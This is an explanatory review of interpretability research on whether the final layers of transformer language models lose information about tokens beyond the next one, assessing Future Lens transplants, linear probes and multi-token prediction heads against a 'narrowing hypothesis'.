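# Decay of information about future tokens in the final layers of language models

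## How hidden states become tokens, and what was found about later tokens

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token so far, the model holds a vector of numbers called the hidden state, which it revises layer by layer. It uses the final version to predict the next token. The hidden state also carries some information about tokens further ahead. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), who knew of no earlier work devoted to this question, studied one model in *Future Lens*. They recovered these later tokens best from its middle layers and less well from its final layers. A natural explanation is that the last layers drop information that does not help predict the next token, but whether the measurements support this depends on some details of how these models work.

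### From text to the next token

Pal and colleagues illustrate their method with the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", which they want the model to continue with "New", "York", "City". They use GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021 with six billion parameters. Like most language models since, GPT-J is a transformer, and these models all go from prompt to continuation in much the same steps.

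The model first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which in GPT-J has 50,400 entries. A long or rare word can take several tokens, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). For simplicity, the running example treats each word as one token.

The model looks up a vector for each token (4,096 numbers long in GPT-J) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (28 in GPT-J). Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "in" can draw on the vectors at "Madison" and "Garden". The feed-forward network works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector already at a position. This running sum is called the residual stream, a way of describing transformers that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

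The equations that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give for a layer make this exact. Write h(i, l) for the hidden state at position i after layer l, with h(i, 0) for the vector that the model first looked up. Leaving out normalization, and pretending that attention has a single head where real models have many, layer l performs two additions:

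m(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + [sum over all j ≤ i of a(i, j) · h(j, l−1) · W]

h(i, l) = m(i, l) + FFN(m(i, l))

Here W is a learned matrix, FFN is the feed-forward network, and a(i, j) is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much position i takes from position j. The condition j ≤ i is the causal mask, which limits position i to drawing only on itself and earlier positions.

After the last layer, the output head normalizes the last hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score for each entry in the vocabulary. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. At "in", "New" has the highest probability. The head runs at every position, so the model also predicts what follows "Square" and "Garden", but only the prediction at the end of the prompt is used to generate new text.

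To get a second token, the model appends "New" to the prompt and runs again. The head at the position of "New" now gives "York", and a third run gives "City". Because of the causal mask, appending "New" doesn't change the hidden states at earlier positions, including "in", and attention at "New" can draw on them. Computation at "in" can therefore help predict "York", even though the model's only prediction at "in" is "New".

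### Counting tokens ahead

The +k token is the token k positions after the current one, so the +1 token is the next token. If the current token is "in" and the text continues "New York City", then "New" is the +1 token, "York" is +2 and "City" is +3.

Papers index future tokens differently, which makes the indices easy to misread. Pal and colleagues use N and count from zero, so their N=1 is the +2 token, though in places they call it the "next token". Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, use k and count from one, as does *LightMTP* (2026), a study of models trained to predict several tokens at once. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, index the later run of the model rather than the token it predicts, so the run at position t+τ predicts the token at t+τ+1.

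| Token, seen from "in" | Notation here | N | k | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "New" | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "York" | +2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| "City" | +3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| the token after "City" | +4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Results "at N=1" and "at k=1" thus concern different tokens. Ma and Rui also use a second index, i, in their experiments on rhyming couplets. It gives a position relative to the line break after the first line, not how far ahead a prediction reaches.

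Pal and colleagues, like Ma and Rui, treat the token the model itself goes on to generate as the correct answer, regardless of what a human author wrote at that point. If GPT-J had continued the example with "Manhattan", "Manhattan" would have been the +1 token to recover.

### Which later steps can use a hidden state

In the first equation above, attention in layer l takes its input from the states after layer l−1. A state after layer l at one position can therefore reach later positions only through attention in the layers above l.

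In a diagram of a toy model with three layers and two positions, "in" and "New", each position is a column with its first vector at the bottom and its output head at the top. Arrows run straight up each column. Diagonal arrows run from the "in" column to the "New" column, each climbing one layer.

| State at "in" | Where it goes within the "in" column | Where it goes in the "New" column |
|---|---|---|
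| First vector | Layer 1 | Attention in layer 1 |
| After layer 1 | Layer 2 | Attention in layer 2 |
| After layer 2 | Layer 3 | Attention in layer 3 |
| After layer 3 | Output head | Nowhere |

No diagonal arrow leaves the top state, because there is no fourth layer. Only the output head reads the last layer's output at "in", which it uses to predict "New".

The number of layers that can still pass a state on to later positions shrinks steadily with depth. In GPT-J, with its 28 layers, attention in fourteen further layers can draw on the state after layer 14. For the state after layer 27 only one such layer remains, and for the state after layer 28 there is none. Late arrival also limits what a later position can do with the information. A feature that first appears at "in" in layer 26 can enter the column for "New" in layer 27 at the earliest, which leaves almost no computation in which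 to turn it into a prediction of "York". (GPT-J runs attention and the feed-forward network of each layer side by side instead of one after the other, according to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). The argument is unaffected, since attention still takes its input from the layer below.)

The only other way the top of the "in" column can affect later text is through the chosen token. The last hidden state determines the probabilities for the +1 token, the model picks "New", and "New" enters the next run at the bottom as an ordinary token. Information about "York" in the last state has no effect on the rest of the text unless it changes the probabilities for the +1 token.

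Such information can still be present in the last layer, because layers add to the residual stream, and what an earlier layer wrote stays in the sum unless a later one cancels it. Wu and colleagues observed this in a two-layer transformer they trained on sequences of random numbers. At each position, the correct answer was either the current number or, with some fixed probability, a sum of sines computed from the ten numbers before it. The sine of the current number was therefore useful only for later answers. The trained model computed it in the first layer, where later positions could access it, and it was still detectable after the second layer, where they no longer could. Wu and colleagues describe it as left over in the residual stream, for the unembedding matrix to remove. A two-layer model has few opportunities to overwrite anything, so this result shows only that leftover information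 can persist to the last layer, not that it does in a model like GPT-J.

### Ways of reading a hidden state

A hidden state is a list of several thousand unlabeled numbers, so researchers need a method to extract a token from it. The earliest methods were designed to extract the +1 token. The logit lens applies the output head directly to the state after an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tuned lens, which corrects the state before applying the output head. For each layer, it replaces the hidden state h with A·h + b, where the matrix A and offset b are trained so that the output matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

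For tokens further ahead, three methods recur.

- A linear probe is a classifier of the form softmax(W·h + b), which researchers train on many hidden states to predict a label. To look for "York" at "in", the label is the +2 token.
- A transplant copies a hidden state into a run on an unrelated prompt, at the same layer, and lets the model carry on from there. If the state from "in" makes a prompt such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" continue with "New York City", the state held enough to produce those words. Pal and colleagues got their best results by swapping the written prompt for a learned one, a sequence of ten vectors that they trained to bring out later tokens.
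- Activation patching overwrites activations in one run with those from a run on a different input and records how the output changes, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in": if a state copied from the first run into the second changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", that state was enough to carry the difference.

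The transplant and activation patching are the same operation used for different purposes. A transplant copies a state into an unrelated prompt to find out what the state contains. Patching typically uses two closely matched prompts to find where the model's output depends on the difference between them. A linear probe does not intervene on the model, so a successful probe shows that a token can be recovered from a state, but not whether the model uses it.

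### Middle layers for later tokens, the last layer for the next one

With the learned prompt, Pal and colleagues recovered the +2 token about 48% of the time from a single hidden state at layer 14 of GPT-J, halfway through the model. Accuracy for later tokens peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy for the +1 token peaked at the last layer. They took this to suggest that the model encodes information about later tokens in its middle layers. They tested only GPT-J, and only tokens up to +4.

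The contrast suggests the narrowing hypothesis, that late layers discard or suppress information about later tokens in favour of information about the +1 token. The transformer's architecture makes this plausible. As the state at "in" passes through the layers, fewer later steps can use its information about "York", and the output head uses the final state only to predict "New".

But a fall in accuracy can also come from the lens used to read the hidden states. The logit lens, for example, can make early layers appear to hold almost nothing about the next (+1) token when a learned lens finds information there. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the logit lens before layer 21, while the tuned lens found sensible ones in the same states. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), a learned lens ranks the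 model's eventual next token first among roughly 100,000 about 20% of the time from layer 1, but the logit lens recovers almost nothing until the final phase.

The transplant also has a weakness that directly affects results for the final layers. It relies on the model's remaining layers to turn the copied state into words. A state copied in at layer 14 has fourteen layers of attention through which to influence the position where the model predicts "York". A state copied in at layer 27 has one, and a state copied in at layer 28 cannot influence that position at all, however much information about "York" it contains. Some of the decline that Pal and colleagues measured with their best method would therefore appear even if the late states had lost no information.

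A linear probe avoids this problem because it does not pass the state through the remaining layers. Its low scores are still ambiguous. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that the state may lack the information or may hold it in a form that no linear readout can recover. But a probe tests the last layer in the same way as the middle ones, so it is the simplest check on whether the decline occurs in the model itself or is caused by the transplant.

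## Linear probes for later tokens, layer by layer

If the late layers of GPT-J lose information about later tokens, linear probes should show the loss as well as transplants do. Several groups have trained such probes, or similar ones, on every layer of a model. The probes recover the +2 token more often than counts of token pairs do, and their accuracy drops quickly for tokens further ahead. It is much less certain whether accuracy also drops in the final layers. None of the groups reports a figure for such a drop, and the clearest late decline they report is for the current token rather than a future one.

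### Training and scoring a probe

Researchers run the model on a large sample of text and save the hidden state at each position after every layer. They train a separate linear probe for each layer and distance k to predict the token k positions later from the hidden state, so 28 layers and four distances require 112 probes. Plotting accuracy on new text against the layer gives one curve for each distance.

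Training a separate probe for each layer makes the comparison between layers fairer. A model might represent "York" along one direction at layer 14 and a different one at layer 27. A probe trained on layer 27 can learn the new direction, as long as a linear readout can still pick out the token.

An accuracy of 25% is hard to interpret without a baseline. The unigram baseline ignores the hidden state and always predicts the most common tokens. A linear probe, softmax(W·h + b), can do the same if W is zero and b contains the log token frequencies. A probe that only matches this baseline has therefore learned nothing useful from the state.

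The bigram baseline uses counts of which token tends to follow which. For the +2 token, it is a more demanding comparison than the unigram baseline, because the +1 token often predicts the +2 token. If a state encoded "New" as the +1 token and nothing about later text, a probe could still guess "York", since "York" often follows "New". A +2 probe can therefore beat the unigram baseline using only information about the +1 token.

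Pal and colleagues built a bigram baseline from 900,000 documents of the Pile, GPT-J's training data, and it got the +2 token right 20.1% of the time. They do not say which token the baseline predicts from. If it predicts from the actual +1 token ("New"), beating it suggests that the state holds information about "York" beyond what follows from "New". If it predicts from only the current token ("in"), it is much easier to beat.

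### Two linear models for GPT-J

Pal and colleagues trained two kinds of linear model on GPT-J. The vocabulary model goes straight from the hidden state to a score for each token in the vocabulary. With G for its learned matrix, and h(i, l) again for the state at position i after layer l:

probabilities for the +k token ≈ softmax(G · h(i, l))

The hidden-state model instead predicts what the last layer will contain at a later position. It then applies GPT-J's own output head, which stays frozen. With F for the learned matrix and L for the last layer:

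h(i+k−1, L) ≈ F · h(i, l)

probabilities for the +k token ≈ head(F · h(i, l))

To predict "York" from "in", this model estimates the last hidden state that GPT-J will compute one position later, at "New". In a normal run, the output head turns that state into "York", so it should also turn a good estimate into "York".

Pal and colleagues trained the linear models on 100,000 tokens from the Pile, with an average of 518 tokens of context, and tested them on another 1,000. They sampled only positions where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token. These positions are more predictable, so the scores are probably higher than they would be on a random sample. Each linear model's score counted only its top prediction.

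The table gives the accuracy of each model at whichever layer was best for it, in percent.

| | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state model | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Vocabulary model | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Bigram baseline | – | 20.1 | – | – |

Both models beat the bigram baseline at +2, by 9 and 7 points. With 1,000 test tokens, the margin of error on each score is about 3 points, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance, although picking the best of 28 layers slightly inflates the models' scores. Both fall well short of the 48% that the same group reached by transplanting states. A linear readout evidently misses a good deal of the information that GPT-J's own layers can extract.

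The +1 column gives an idea of how much a linear probe can miss, even when the information is certainly present and easy to read. A vocabulary model trained on the last layer could come close to 100% by copying the matrix in GPT-J's output head, but the best layer reached only 85.7%. The likely reason is too little training data, since the matrix G has about 206 million entries and 100,000 training tokens give an average of two examples per vocabulary entry. The hidden-state model uses GPT-J's own output head and only has to learn the matrix F, which has about 17 million entries. It reached 98.0% on the same data, about 12 points higher.

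Pal and colleagues also measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that GPT-J gives to the probe's top guess. At +2 the best average was 14.1 for the hidden-state model and 15.3 for the vocabulary model. If the logarithm is natural, a surprisal of 14 corresponds to a probability of about one in a million, so many wrong guesses must have been tokens to which GPT-J gave almost no probability. Surprisal was slightly lower at +3 and +4 even though accuracy fell, so by this measure the models did not get worse with distance.

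### How far ahead the probes work

Ma and Rui trained similar probes on three much larger and more recent models, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B. They took 1,200 sequences from the Pile, 1,000 for training and 200 for validation, and had each model continue them by always choosing its most probable token. The probes had to predict the tokens of these continuations. A prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five. This makes the scores higher than those for GPT-J, and the two sets are not comparable.

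In all three models, accuracy fell steadily with distance. At +8 it was no better than the unigram baseline at any layer. Ma and Rui wanted this result as a control for an experiment on rhyming couplets, in which the rhyme word came about eight tokens later. It showed that their probes could not normally predict tokens that far ahead.

Their curves are probably noisier than they claim. They describe them as practically free of noise because each score is based on about 21,000 tokens and has a margin of error of about half a point. But those tokens come from only 200 sequences, and tokens from the same passage share a topic and style, so they don't count as independent samples. The extra noise is unlikely to explain the overall fall with distance, but it could explain a small difference between two neighbouring layers.

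The +8 result doesn't show whether late layers lose information, because the probes found none about the +8 token in the middle layers either. A loss could only show up at shorter distances, such as +2 and +3, where the probes do detect information. The unigram baseline is a weak comparison there, since a probe can beat it at +2 by predicting the +1 token and then the token that usually follows it.

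The same result also makes it unclear how much information the states contain about the +8 token. The probes had roughly as much training data as those for GPT-J, around 100,000 positions if the training sequences were as long as the validation ones. For GPT-J, that was too little data for the vocabulary model to predict even the +1 token reliably.

### The final layers

So far, then, probe accuracy clearly depends on distance. The narrowing hypothesis is about depth, and here the published results say surprisingly little.

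In their discussion, Pal and colleagues claim the middle-layer peak only for the learned prompt. Their only comment on the linear models in late layers is that the hidden-state model does marginally better than the vocabulary model. This comparison between two readouts of the same states does not show whether either one declines.

Some of their other numbers allow a rough check. They break down +2 accuracy at layer 14 by the type of the current token, including whether it has fewer than four characters. The two length groups cover every token, so the average of their accuracies, weighted by their shares of the test set (57.8% and 42.2%), gives an overall score.

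| +2 accuracy (%) | Layer 14, recomputed | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state model | 24.7 | 29.2 |
| Vocabulary model | 25.4 | 27.5 |

The recomputed figures are approximate. For the learned prompt, which peaks at layer 14, the same calculation gives 49.1%, while Pal and colleagues report 48.4%. Still, the hidden-state model's gap of 4.5 points suggests that it does best at a layer other than 14. The vocabulary model's gap is small enough to be noise. The scores for layer 14 and the best layer don't show whether the best layer is earlier or later than 14. If it is later, the linear models and the transplants give different results for where information about "York" is easiest to find. If it is earlier, the decline starts sooner than the transplants suggest.

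Ma and Rui likewise discuss their general-text curves only in terms of distance. They do not say whether the +1 or +2 curve falls in the last layers of any of the three models.

Probes for a token already in the text do show a late decline in accuracy. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) uses linear probes to identify the current token from its hidden state. Their accuracy is high in the earliest layers, then falls, partly recovers in later layers, and drops again near the end. If the current token is "in", for example, a probe would identify it less accurately in the last few layers.

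If the final layers also make the current token harder to read, a late drop for future tokens need not reflect anything specific to planning or later text. The final layers might be discarding any information that does not help predict the +1 token, which would be a broader version of the narrowing hypothesis. They might also just rearrange the vector in a way that makes most information harder for a linear probe to find. Training +2 probes and current-token probes on the same states would at least show whether one curve falls further than the other.

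An average over all positions can also hide differences between them. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) uses linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to recover tokens from three positions back to one position ahead. At the last token of a name or other subject, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes become unable to recover the preceding tokens or even "Wars" itself. This does not happen at other types of token. The probes do not cover +2, but the result shows that probe accuracy can fall at one kind of position without falling at others. A modest average decline at +2 could come from a small loss at every position or a large loss at a few.

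### Teaching early layers to predict the next token

Another way to test the narrowing hypothesis is to change how strongly a layer focuses on the +1 token and see how this affects information about later tokens. *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (Suleymanzade, McLeish et al., 2026) reports such a comparison. The paper is mainly about speeding up text generation by drafting several tokens at once, which is easier if early hidden states already contain information about later tokens.

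They compared the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B with a LayerSkip version of it. Normal training scores only the last layer's prediction of the next (+1) token. LayerSkip fine-tuning also scores predictions from earlier layers, which pushes those layers towards predicting it.

For each layer and each distance from +1 to +3, Suleymanzade and colleagues trained a linear reader of the form

probabilities for the +k token = head(A · h(i, l))

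where the head is the model's own and stays frozen. This looks like the hidden-state model for GPT-J, but the training differs. Pal and colleagues trained F to approximate a future hidden state, whereas A only has to make the correct token probable. A starts out as the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged. At the last layer, the +1 reader therefore begins with exactly the model's normal prediction.

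Suleymanzade and colleagues trained the readers on 6,300 sequences of worked mathematics solutions, Python programs and reasoning problems. They tested them on GSM8K and MATH-500 for mathematics, HumanEval+ and MBPP+ for code, and BBH for general reasoning. They gave both models the same reference solutions and counted the next token in that text as the correct answer, rather than the token the model would have generated. If a solution continued with "therefore" where Llama would have written "so", the correct answer was "therefore".

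At +1, the linear probes did better on LayerSkip than on plain Llama at every intermediate layer, by up to 22 points. At the final layer, they did as well or better on plain Llama. LayerSkip's advantage persisted at +2 and +3 but shrank with distance, except at +3 on HumanEval+, where results for the two models were within a point of each other at all layers.

This result doesn't fit well with a simple version of the narrowing hypothesis, in which a hidden state has limited room and information about the +1 token displaces information about later tokens. Fine-tuning pushed LayerSkip's early layers towards predicting the +1 token, yet the probes recovered more about the +2 and +3 tokens. LayerSkip also isn't simply a better model overall, since it had no advantage at +1 in the final layer.

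However, the +2 gain might be a by-product of the +1 gain. A layer that already encodes "New" as the next token makes "York" easier to guess, even if it contains no other information about "York". This would also explain why the gain shrinks with distance, because "New" helps predict "York" more than it helps predict the token after "York". Suleymanzade and colleagues did not test how well the +2 token could be guessed from the +1 token alone, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

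It also concerns early and intermediate layers, whereas the narrowing hypothesis is about the last ones. The written results compare the two models at a given layer. They do not show whether +2 or +3 accuracy falls between the middle and the end of either model, or whether +1 accuracy ever drops from one layer to the next.

### Mixing layers to predict the +2 token

If the late layers have discarded information about the +2 token, giving a predictor access to earlier layers should help. Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025) tried this in *On Multi-Token Prediction for Efficient LLM Inference* after finding it hard to add a +2 predictor to models that were already trained.

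Mehra and colleagues first looked at how early a model settles on its next token. They applied the logit lens to each intermediate layer and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting probabilities and the model's final ones. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. In large models, the intermediate predictions came close to the final one relatively early. They concluded that the network had probably discarded information needed to predict further ahead.

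The measurement tracks only predictions of the +1 token, and a state can hold information about "York" that does not affect those predictions. The early convergence shows that intermediate layers already specialise in the +1 token. It does not show whether they lose information about the +2 token, which needs a separate test.

For that test they used Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on German-to-English translation. They replaced the model's last layer with two parallel copies of such a layer, called heads, one to predict the +1 token and the other the +2 token. These heads are more powerful than linear probes because they can also use earlier positions through attention. Normally both heads read the state after the second-to-last layer. In the alternative version, each head reads a weighted sum of the states after all layers up to that one, and learns the weights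 during training.

The table shows the percentage of times the correct +2 token was among the top five predictions. The two versions used the same training method apart from the weighted sum.

| Model size | Second-to-last layer only | Weighted mix of layers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 56.2 | 59.0 | +2.8 |
| 1B | 61.8 | 62.3 | +0.5 |
| 1.4B | 62.9 | 64.2 | +1.3 |
| 2.8B | 66.7 | 65.9 | −0.8 |

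The mix did better in the three smaller models and slightly worse in the largest. Each score is based on 1,000 tokens (the last 20 from each of 50 translations), so the margin of error is about 3 points and the differences could all be noise. The pattern across sizes also does not fit the explanation well. Mehra and colleagues found early specialisation mainly in large models, so earlier layers should have helped the largest model most.

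The experiment is also a weak test of what late layers discard, because Mehra and colleagues fine-tuned the rest of the model together with the heads. This training could have caused the late layers to retain information about the +2 token, which would leave less for the mix to add.

They computed their reference score for the +2 token without a +2 head, by fine-tuning an ordinary model on the same task and summing over the likely +1 tokens. For example, the probability of "York" two tokens after "in" is the probability of "New" times the probability of "York" after "New", plus the same product for "Manhattan" and every other candidate. This method scored between 68.2% and 77.7% depending on model size, well above any of the heads. But it runs the model again for every candidate, so it uses computation that has not yet happened at "in". The heads may have scored lower because the late layers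 discarded information about "York", or because the model had not yet computed it.

Fine-tuning gives the clearest sign of a conflict between the two tokens. With the original model frozen and only the heads trained, the 2.8B model reached 85.6% accuracy at +1 and 60.7% at +2. When Mehra and colleagues fine-tuned the rest of the model as well, +2 accuracy rose to between 64.5% and 66.7%, while +1 accuracy fell to between 82.8% and 83.9%. Accuracy changed in the same directions for all four model sizes and all five variants of joint training, although some of the +1 losses were as small as 0.1 points. This is the expected result if the two predictions compete for the same hidden state, but it does not show in which layers of an ordinary model the +2 token becomes harder to predict.

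## Moving a hidden state into another prompt to read later tokens

Linear probes don't show whether "York" becomes harder to find in GPT-J's last layers. The main evidence that it does comes from Pal and colleagues, who moved hidden states into other prompts. It therefore matters how much of the decline they found in the late layers is caused by the method itself.

### One transplant, step by step

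To test the state at "in" after layer 14, Pal and colleagues first run GPT-J on the original prompt, save that state, and let the model continue the text so they know which tokens to look for. They then run GPT-J on a generic prompt and, after layer 14, replace the vector at the last position with the saved state. Layers 15 to 28 run as usual.

The output head at that position gives the +1 prediction, which should be "New" if the transplant worked. To get the +2 prediction, they append "New" to the generic prompt, run it again with the same vector overwritten, and read the prediction at "New". Writing G for GPT-J and c for the generic prompt:

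+2 prediction = G(c + "New", with the state at the end of c after layer l replaced by h("in", l))

For the +3 token they append "New York", and for the +4 token they append "New York City". They use the tokens from the original run, even if the transplanted run would have produced different ones.

Supplying the correct tokens stops one early mistake from ruining all later predictions, but it also adds information that did not come from the hidden state. GPT-J might predict "York" after "New" without a transplant, and "City" after "New York" is even easier to predict.

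Pal and colleagues tried four written prompts. The best accuracy at +2 was 20.8%, about the same as their bigram baseline's 20.1%. Transplanting the states into these prompts therefore gave no clear evidence that they held information about the +2 token beyond common word pairs.

### Training the prompt

A written prompt can fail even if the state contains the right information, because nothing in the prompt directs the model to use it. For their learned prompt, Pal and colleagues trained a separate set of ten vectors for each of the 28 layers and left GPT-J's own weights unchanged. Training adjusted the vectors to minimise

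KL(prediction at "New" in the transplanted run; prediction at "New" in the original run)

where KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The ideal prompt would make the transplanted run predict the +2 token exactly as GPT-J did with the whole original text in front of it.

Prompts trained for the +2 token also worked well at +3 and +4. Prompts trained for other distances did badly at +2, so the main results all use the +2 prompts.

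The trained vectors probably work better because attention in the upper layers can draw on them as well as on the inserted state. They can provide a context in which GPT-J carries the relevant parts of the state forward to the next position. The vectors are unlikely to have memorised the answers, because ten vectors of 4,096 numbers contain only about 41,000 trained values per layer, compared with about 17 million in the hidden-state linear model's matrix, and Pal and colleagues trained them on a tenth of the data. Most of the improvement presumably comes from knowledge already in GPT-J's weights.

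That makes a high score harder to interpret. Perhaps the state at "in" contains only "Madison Square Garden", and the layers above the transplant work out that it is in New York. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework that treats Future Lens and many other methods as variants of one operation, and it makes this point about transplants in general. The computation after the insertion can add information, so a success shows what the model can derive from the state, which may be more than the state contains.

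### How much the transplants recovered

The table gives the best accuracy at any layer, in percent.

| | +2, given "New" | +3, given "New York" | +4, given "New York City" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| Written prompt | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |

The learned prompt's wrong guesses were also more plausible. At +2, the average surprisal of all its guesses, right and wrong, was 4.5 under GPT-J's own predictions, compared with 8.8 for the written prompts and 14.1 for the hidden-state linear model.

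Accuracy with the written prompts rises with distance, while accuracy for the linear models falls. The supplied tokens probably explain the difference, since a transplanted run gets one more correct token at each step and the linear models get only the state. It would be odd if the state itself held more about "City" than about "York". Measuring the state's contribution would require running the same prompt and supplied tokens with an unrelated state inserted, which Pal and colleagues do not report doing. Their bigram baseline is a partial substitute for this control at +2, but there is no substitute at +3 or +4.

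They broke down +2 accuracy at layer 14 by the current token's type. The learned prompt's advantage over the linear models was largest after longer tokens (52.1% against about 24%) and after lowercase tokens that begin with a space. They suggest that a linear readout may miss information about how to complete long words. They write that the learned prompt did better for every type of token, but in their own figures it reached 23.3% after uppercase tokens without a leading space, below both linear models. Only about two dozen test tokens were of this type, so the exception probably means little.

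Accuracy depended heavily on how confident the model was.

| Model confidence | +2 accuracy with the learned prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–30% | 26% |
| 30–60% | 57% |
| 60–90% | 77% |
| 90–100% | 95% |

Pal and colleagues conclude that users can generally trust the predicted tokens when the model is confident. This is useful for reading ahead, but it is weaker evidence about what the hidden state contains, because high confidence occurs where text is easy to predict. In a stock phrase, the supplied +1 token may be enough to determine the next one, and a bigram model would also do well. There are no bigram scores for each confidence group to compare with.

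The method was slightly less accurate on named entities of several tokens, such as "New York City", than on the test set as a whole. Its accuracy on these entities was 44% at +2, 42% at +3 and 37% at +4. These results do not support the idea that the method works mainly on names, which GPT-J could store as units.

### "Marty McFly from"

Pal and colleagues used the learned prompts to build a display that shows the four tokens each hidden state leads to. Their example is the text "Marty McFly from", about the hero of the film *Back to the Future*. At "from", the states in the lower layers mostly lead to places, such as "Australia" or "Boston". Films enter at around layer 7, and pieces of the title at layer 13. The last few layers look like this:

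| Layer at "from" | Four tokens produced |
|---|---|
| 23 | 1984 Back to the |
| 24 | 1989 to the Future |
| 25 | Back to the Future |
| 26 | Back movie "Back |
| 27 | the movie "Back |
| 28 | Back future. (then a line break) |

When moved into another prompt, the hidden state from layer 25 produces the full title, but those from the next three layers do not. At first sight, this fits the narrowing hypothesis. By the final layer, GPT-J predicts "Back" as the next token, and the hidden state no longer seems to contain the rest of the title.

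The bottom row of the display, which covers all five positions in the text, suggests another explanation. GPT-J splits the text into "Mart", "y", "Mc", "Fly" and "from". After layer 28, the state at "Mart" produces "y" and then two line breaks and "The". The state at "y" produces "Mc" and then "and I'm", and the state at "Mc" produces "Fly" followed by a full stop and line breaks. Each time, the first token is right and the rest is filler unrelated to Marty McFly. The transplant does not produce the +2 token even when that token continues a name already begun, as "Fly" does for the state at "y".

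### Why accuracy has to fall in late layers

The filler is to be expected from the equation for the transplant. For example, with a learned prompt of ten vectors, the saved state is inserted at position 10 and "New" is at position 11. If the saved state comes from layer l, position 11 can use it only in the 28 − l layers above the insertion, which is 14 layers for l = 14, three for l = 25 and none for l = 28. In the layers below, position 11 uses the prompt's own state at position 10 instead.

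At layer 28 the saved state drops out of the +2 prediction altogether:

+2 prediction = G(c + "New")

The same holds at +3 and +4. GPT-J has to predict from the prompt and the supplied token, however much the state contains about "York". Training the prompt can still help, but only by improving GPT-J's predictions of what usually follows "New", which is what a bigram model predicts. If the bigram baseline also predicts from the +1 token, its 20.1% is a rough estimate of where the learned prompt's +2 curve must end.

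For the +1 token the effect runs the other way. The output head reads position 10 directly, so a state inserted after layer 28 goes straight into the head and should reproduce GPT-J's original prediction. The prompt makes no difference at this point. That fits the reported scores: learned and written prompts have the same best accuracy at +1, 97.0%, and the same surprisal. (An exact copy should score 100%, and Pal and colleagues do not explain the missing three points.)

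The method would therefore give a curve that peaks at the last layer for the +1 token and one that ends at a floor for later tokens, even if the model's late states kept all their information. Pal and colleagues do not discuss this when they interpret the middle-layer peak.

The derivation determines only where the curves end. It does not predict a peak at layer 14 or show how much of the fall between layers 14 and 27 comes from having fewer layers left. In the Marty McFly example, three layers were enough to produce the whole title. If three were usually enough, accuracy should stay high until about layer 25, and an earlier decline would suggest that the states themselves change.

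Other experiments suggest that the useful range often ends sooner. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) describes transplanting hidden states between questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?" and the same question about France. When the states for "France" replace those for "Italy" at a low layer, the model answers "Paris". When the replacement happens above a certain layer, which differs between models, it still answers "Rome". By then, the relevant information from "Italy" has presumably reached the position that produces the answer, so the replacement comes too late even though several layers remain.

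Ghandeharioun and colleagues come closest to publishing this argument, though they make it about their own experiments. They inserted hidden states for names into a prompt that ended in the placeholder "x" and asked Vicuna 13B to describe them. As the layer increased, the state for "Paris Hilton" produced descriptions of a pasta, then Hilton hotels, and by layer 6, Paris Hilton. From layer 7 onwards, the model began to describe "x" instead, as a "placeholder for a variable or concept". The information about Paris Hilton is unlikely to have disappeared within one layer. They attribute the change to "placeholder contamination", in which later positions can still draw on the original "x" in the layers below the transplant. They note that this affects only outputs of more than one token.

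A learned prompt may reduce the contamination, since training can find a placeholder that interferes less than "x" does, but the number of layers above the transplant stays the same.

Same-layer transplants remain common. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) inserts states from written-out reasoning into a prompt that asks only for the answer, so that only the layers above the insertion process them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does the same with layers 27, 29 and 31 of the 32-layer LLaMA 3.1 8B. Late layers are a reasonable choice when the first token determines the answer. For longer answers, a state inserted at layer 31 can directly influence the remaining tokens through at most one layer of attention.

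### Giving late states more layers to work with

Future Lens changes the layer a state comes from (the source layer) and the layer where it enters the second run (the target layer) together, so its results don't show whether a fall in +2 accuracy comes from the states or from the readout. A better test would vary the two layers separately. If every state entered after layer 5, whether it came from layer 14 or layer 27, each would have 23 layers above it, and a fall in +2 accuracy for late source layers would mean that the states themselves had changed. If the same layer-14 state were instead inserted at higher and higher target layers, any fall would have to come from the readout.

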